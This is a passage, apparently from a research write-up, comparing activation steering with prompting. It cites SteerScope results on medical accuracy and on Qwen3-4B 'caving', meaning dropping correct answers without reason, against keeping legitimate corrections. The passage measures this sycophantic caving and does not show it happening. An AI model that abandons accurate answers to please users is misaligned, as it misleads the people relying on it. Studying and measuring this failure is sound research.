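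Finally, steering should have to outperform prompting, but no activation method clearly did in SteerScope. Prompting is less effective against some failures. None of Liu's ten prompts reliably improved medical accuracy, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, caving fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. But the instruction preserved correction, at 14.2% compared with 13.4% before, whereas the steering vector had almost eliminated it.
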